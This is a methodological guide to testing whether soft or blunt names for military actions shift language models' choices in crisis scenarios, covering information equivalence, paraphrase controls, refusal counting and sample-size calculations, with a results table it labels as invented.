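A blunt name shouldn't add facts. For example, "Launch deadly bombing raids" states a consequence that "Launch air strikes" doesn't. It also helps to rename one action at a time and leave the others plain. One action's share of the choices can only rise if another's falls, so the effects may cancel out if every action gets a soft name at once.

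For this test, the model should answer with a letter, because writing out the action's name could itself affect the choice. The labels should rotate along with the order.

### Tone and missing information

A euphemism can remove information as well as change the tone. "Kinetic response" suggests a smaller operation and might also imply that the other side attacked first.

Survey researchers have the same problem. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that calling a country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Comparing two wordings isolates the effect of the intended change only if people's other beliefs are the same under both. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) extends the point to language models, which may fill in missing details differently for each version of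 a prompt.

In Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't solve the problem. Stating background details helped, but only for those details and closely related ones. If a description gives only the death toll, the model's choice may therefore still depend on an assumption about who attacked first. The text beside the action's name should cover everything the name could imply, including the targets, the deaths and whether the strike is retaliation.

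### Crossing names with consequences

The two-by-two design varies whether an action's name is soft or blunt and whether its consequences are stated. A list that includes consequences should include them for every action, because a death toll beside only one would make that action stand out. In lists without consequences, neutral text of similar length, such as the name of the ministry that would carry out the action, can keep the format the same.

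The invented results below show how often four models chose the air strikes, in 400 runs per cell.

| Model | Soft, omitted | Blunt, omitted | Soft, stated | Blunt, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 24% | 31% | 29% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 40% | 21% |
| C | 44% | 24% | 36% | 26% |
| D | 44% | 24% | 2% | 1% |

All four models favor the soft name by 20 points when the list omits the consequences of each action. Stating the consequences shrinks model A's gap to 2 points, which suggests that it had been inferring them from the name. Model B's gap is still 19 points, which suggests that it responds to the name's tone. Model C's gap halves, so both the missing information and the tone probably matter.

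Including the consequences nearly removes the gap for both model A and model D, but the soft name still affects model D's choices. Model D hardly ever chooses the strikes once the consequences are included, so its gap can't be large. The remaining effect shows up in the odds, the number of times the model chose an action divided by the number of times it didn't. The soft name multiplies model D's odds of striking by 2.5 without the consequences and by 2.0 with them. For model A, the multiplier falls from 2.5 to 1.1.

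The researcher should test the change in the gap directly. Finding a significant gap in one condition and no significant gap in the other doesn't show that the gap changed, because the two gaps may still be close. For model A, the gap shrank by 18 points, with a margin of error of 9. The remaining gap of 2 points has a margin of about 6, so it could be as large as 8. The researcher should decide before seeing the results how small a gap must be to count as "vanished".

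Euphemisms tend to produce model C's pattern in people. Walker and colleagues found this with detailed descriptions, and *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports the same when researchers prompted people to translate euphemisms for bribery and fraud into plain terms.

The closest experiment with models changed the wording of outcomes instead of the names of actions. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one scenario, the certain outcome was described either as 200 of 600 people being saved or as 400 dying. Before choosing, a model could read up to four short cards about the options. Without cards, the models picked the certain outcome 27 to 79 percentage points less often when it was worded as a loss. With cards,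 the gap fell from 62 to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o mini.

Those results can't fully separate the effect of information from that of tone, because most of the details added on the cards counted against the gamble. These details may have pushed models toward the certain outcome under both wordings, making them behave much like model D. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap over all versions of the scenarios fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with them, but the effect measured in odds was about the same. The prompts with cards also had an extra step. None of the six models reasoned before answering, so the effect sizes may not apply to models that do.

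### Checking what the model understood

If model B's gap remains when the consequences are stated, it could still come from a fact that the list leaves out. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) recommend negative controls, which are questions whose answers the experimental change shouldn't affect. They had models simulate survey respondents of a given age and sex, then showed the models different leading statements. The statements shifted the simulated people's background traits, which came from a set that included party and race, although reading a statement can't change a real person's race.

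In a crisis test, the researcher can ask the model "Did the other side attack first?" in a separate conversation with the same prompt and list. If the model says yes in 70 percent of runs with the soft name and 45 percent with the blunt one, the name has changed the model's assumptions about the situation as well as the tone, and the researcher should specify in the scenario who attacked first. Lin and colleagues found that adding details closely related to the choice usually reduced such shifts, while adding generic details sometimes increased them.

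The model should also rank the actions by severity, again in a separate conversation so that the ranking can't influence the choice, and again from a shuffled list. If "Launch kinetic response" ranks as less severe than "Launch bombing raids" only when the list omits the consequences, the model is probably missing the harm because of the softer name. If the two rank equally once the list states the consequences but the choices still differ, the model recognizes the harm and something else about the name affects its choice.

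A severity rating from 0 to 100 can detect smaller changes than a ranking, in which the strikes may stay third even if they seem somewhat milder. Some models may also barely respond to changes in meaning, as happened with GPT-4o mini when Schröder and colleagues changed "shame" to "shave". To check for this, the researcher can add a version with 2,000 deaths instead of 200. If the rating doesn't rise, equal ratings for the soft and blunt names are only weak evidence that the wording has no effect.

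### Ordinary prompt noise

Even a rewording that is neither softer nor blunter can change a model's answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of a prompt moved a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by about 3. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reports on seven models in a game with a default choice. Four mostly rejected a clearly bad default, but three of those four chose it most of the time after a trivial rewording.

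A wording test needs neutral paraphrases for comparison. One kind replaces an action's name with an equally plain one, such as "Launch air attacks" for "Launch air strikes". If that changes how often the model chooses the action by 8 percentage points, a 10-point gap between a soft name and a blunt one is weak evidence of a tone effect. The other kind rewords the scenario around the list without changing any facts. The test then uses both the soft and the blunt name in each version of the scenario.

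A statistical test that ignores variation between paraphrases can be badly misleading. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had models simulate shoppers and respond to different messages about buying sneakers. They split the messages into two groups that meant the same thing and tested for a difference. A standard test should have given a false positive 5 percent of the time, but with 50 simulated shoppers it did so more than half the time for most models. A paraphrase tends to move all the simulated shoppers in the same direction, so their responses aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence.

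Their alternative is easy to adapt to a crisis list:

1. For each version of the scenario, subtract the strike rate under the blunt name from the rate under the soft name.
2. Average these differences.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, recalculate the average, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Count how often the recalculated average is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

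Five versions are too few. They allow only 32 patterns of signs, so even if all five differences are equal, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With ten versions, the p-value can be as low as 0.002.

For a fixed number of runs, testing more paraphrases works better than repeating each one more often. Helm and Priebe compared messages about sneakers and boots, using 50 simulated shoppers. For Mistral's 8B model, 20 paraphrases with 5 runs each detected a difference 67 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for 5 paraphrases with 20 runs each.

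*QSTN* (2025) presents a tool that can automatically generate paraphrases, synonyms, and new orders and labels, but someone still has to read what it generates. Chandramouli and Gernand used a model outside their test to write the paraphrases, then checked that every number and the gain or loss wording matched the original.

### Mild actions, refusals and extreme rates

Renaming mild actions as well as violent ones tests whether a wording effect depends on violence. In *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, people judged both ethical and unethical business practices more favorably when they were described with euphemisms. If changing "Offer to haggle" to "Offer constructive engagement" increases how often a model chooses the action as much as changing "Launch bombing raids" to "Launch kinetic response" does, the model may be favoring official-sounding language regardless of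 how violent the action is.

Refusals need to be counted separately here too, because blunt names might cause more of them. Suppose that in 100 runs under the blunt name, a model strikes 20 times, refuses to answer 20 times and chooses something else 60 times. In 100 runs under the soft name, it strikes 25 times and never refuses. Dropping the refusals gives a strike rate of 25 percent for both names, which hides the effect of the wording. Repeating the question until the model answers can hide it too.

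A wording test, like an order test, needs a decision on which the model's choice varies. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures how adding "right?" to a question affects a model's agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement fell from 24 to 4 percent with one version of the question, and from 59 to 8 percent with another. The drop was more than twice as large from the higher starting point, partly because agreement could fall further. The pilot should use the plain name and look for a rate between 30 and 70 percent, both with and without the consequences, to avoid model D's problem.

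### How many runs

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of runs needed in each cell:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates under the two names, and p̄ is their average. 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 40 and 30 percent, the numerator is about 3.56 and the denominator is 0.01, so each cell needs 356 runs.

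| Rate under one name | Rate under the other | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 32 |
| 40% | 20% | 82 |
| 40% | 30% | 356 |
| 40% | 35% | about 1,470 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 30 runs per cell were more than enough to detect a drop from 40 to 0 percent (p = 0.0001). If the true rates were 40 and 30 percent, the same number of runs would detect the difference only about one time in eight.

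Some studies need fewer runs because they test for an effect in only one direction. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) planned for 138 trials to detect an effect equivalent to the difference between 40 and 26 percent. That number is consistent with a one-sided test, while a two-sided test would need 175. A wording test should be two-sided, because a blunt name for an action could make the model either more or less likely to choose it.

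Showing that a gap shrinks takes more runs than showing that it exists, because the estimate combines the chance variation of four cells instead of two. Suppose a model chooses an action 40 percent of the time under one name and 30 percent under the other when the consequences are not stated, and 35 percent under both names when they are. Detecting that change takes about 710 runs per cell, or 2,840 in total, for one action at one decision.

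These figures assume that runs are independent and that the gap is the same in every paraphrase of the scenario. If the gap typically varies by 10 points between paraphrases, 360 runs per cell spread over 20 paraphrases have roughly a two-thirds chance of detecting a 10-point average gap, instead of 80 percent. With only five paraphrases, the margin of error can't fall below about 9 points, however many runs the researcher adds.

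In Chandramouli and Gernand's results on decisions, nearly all of GPT-4.1's remaining gap with cards came from the one scenario with a statement that people would die. Without that scenario, the gap was at most 1 point. A researcher's conclusion about whether the model was still sensitive to wording would therefore have depended on which scenarios they tested.
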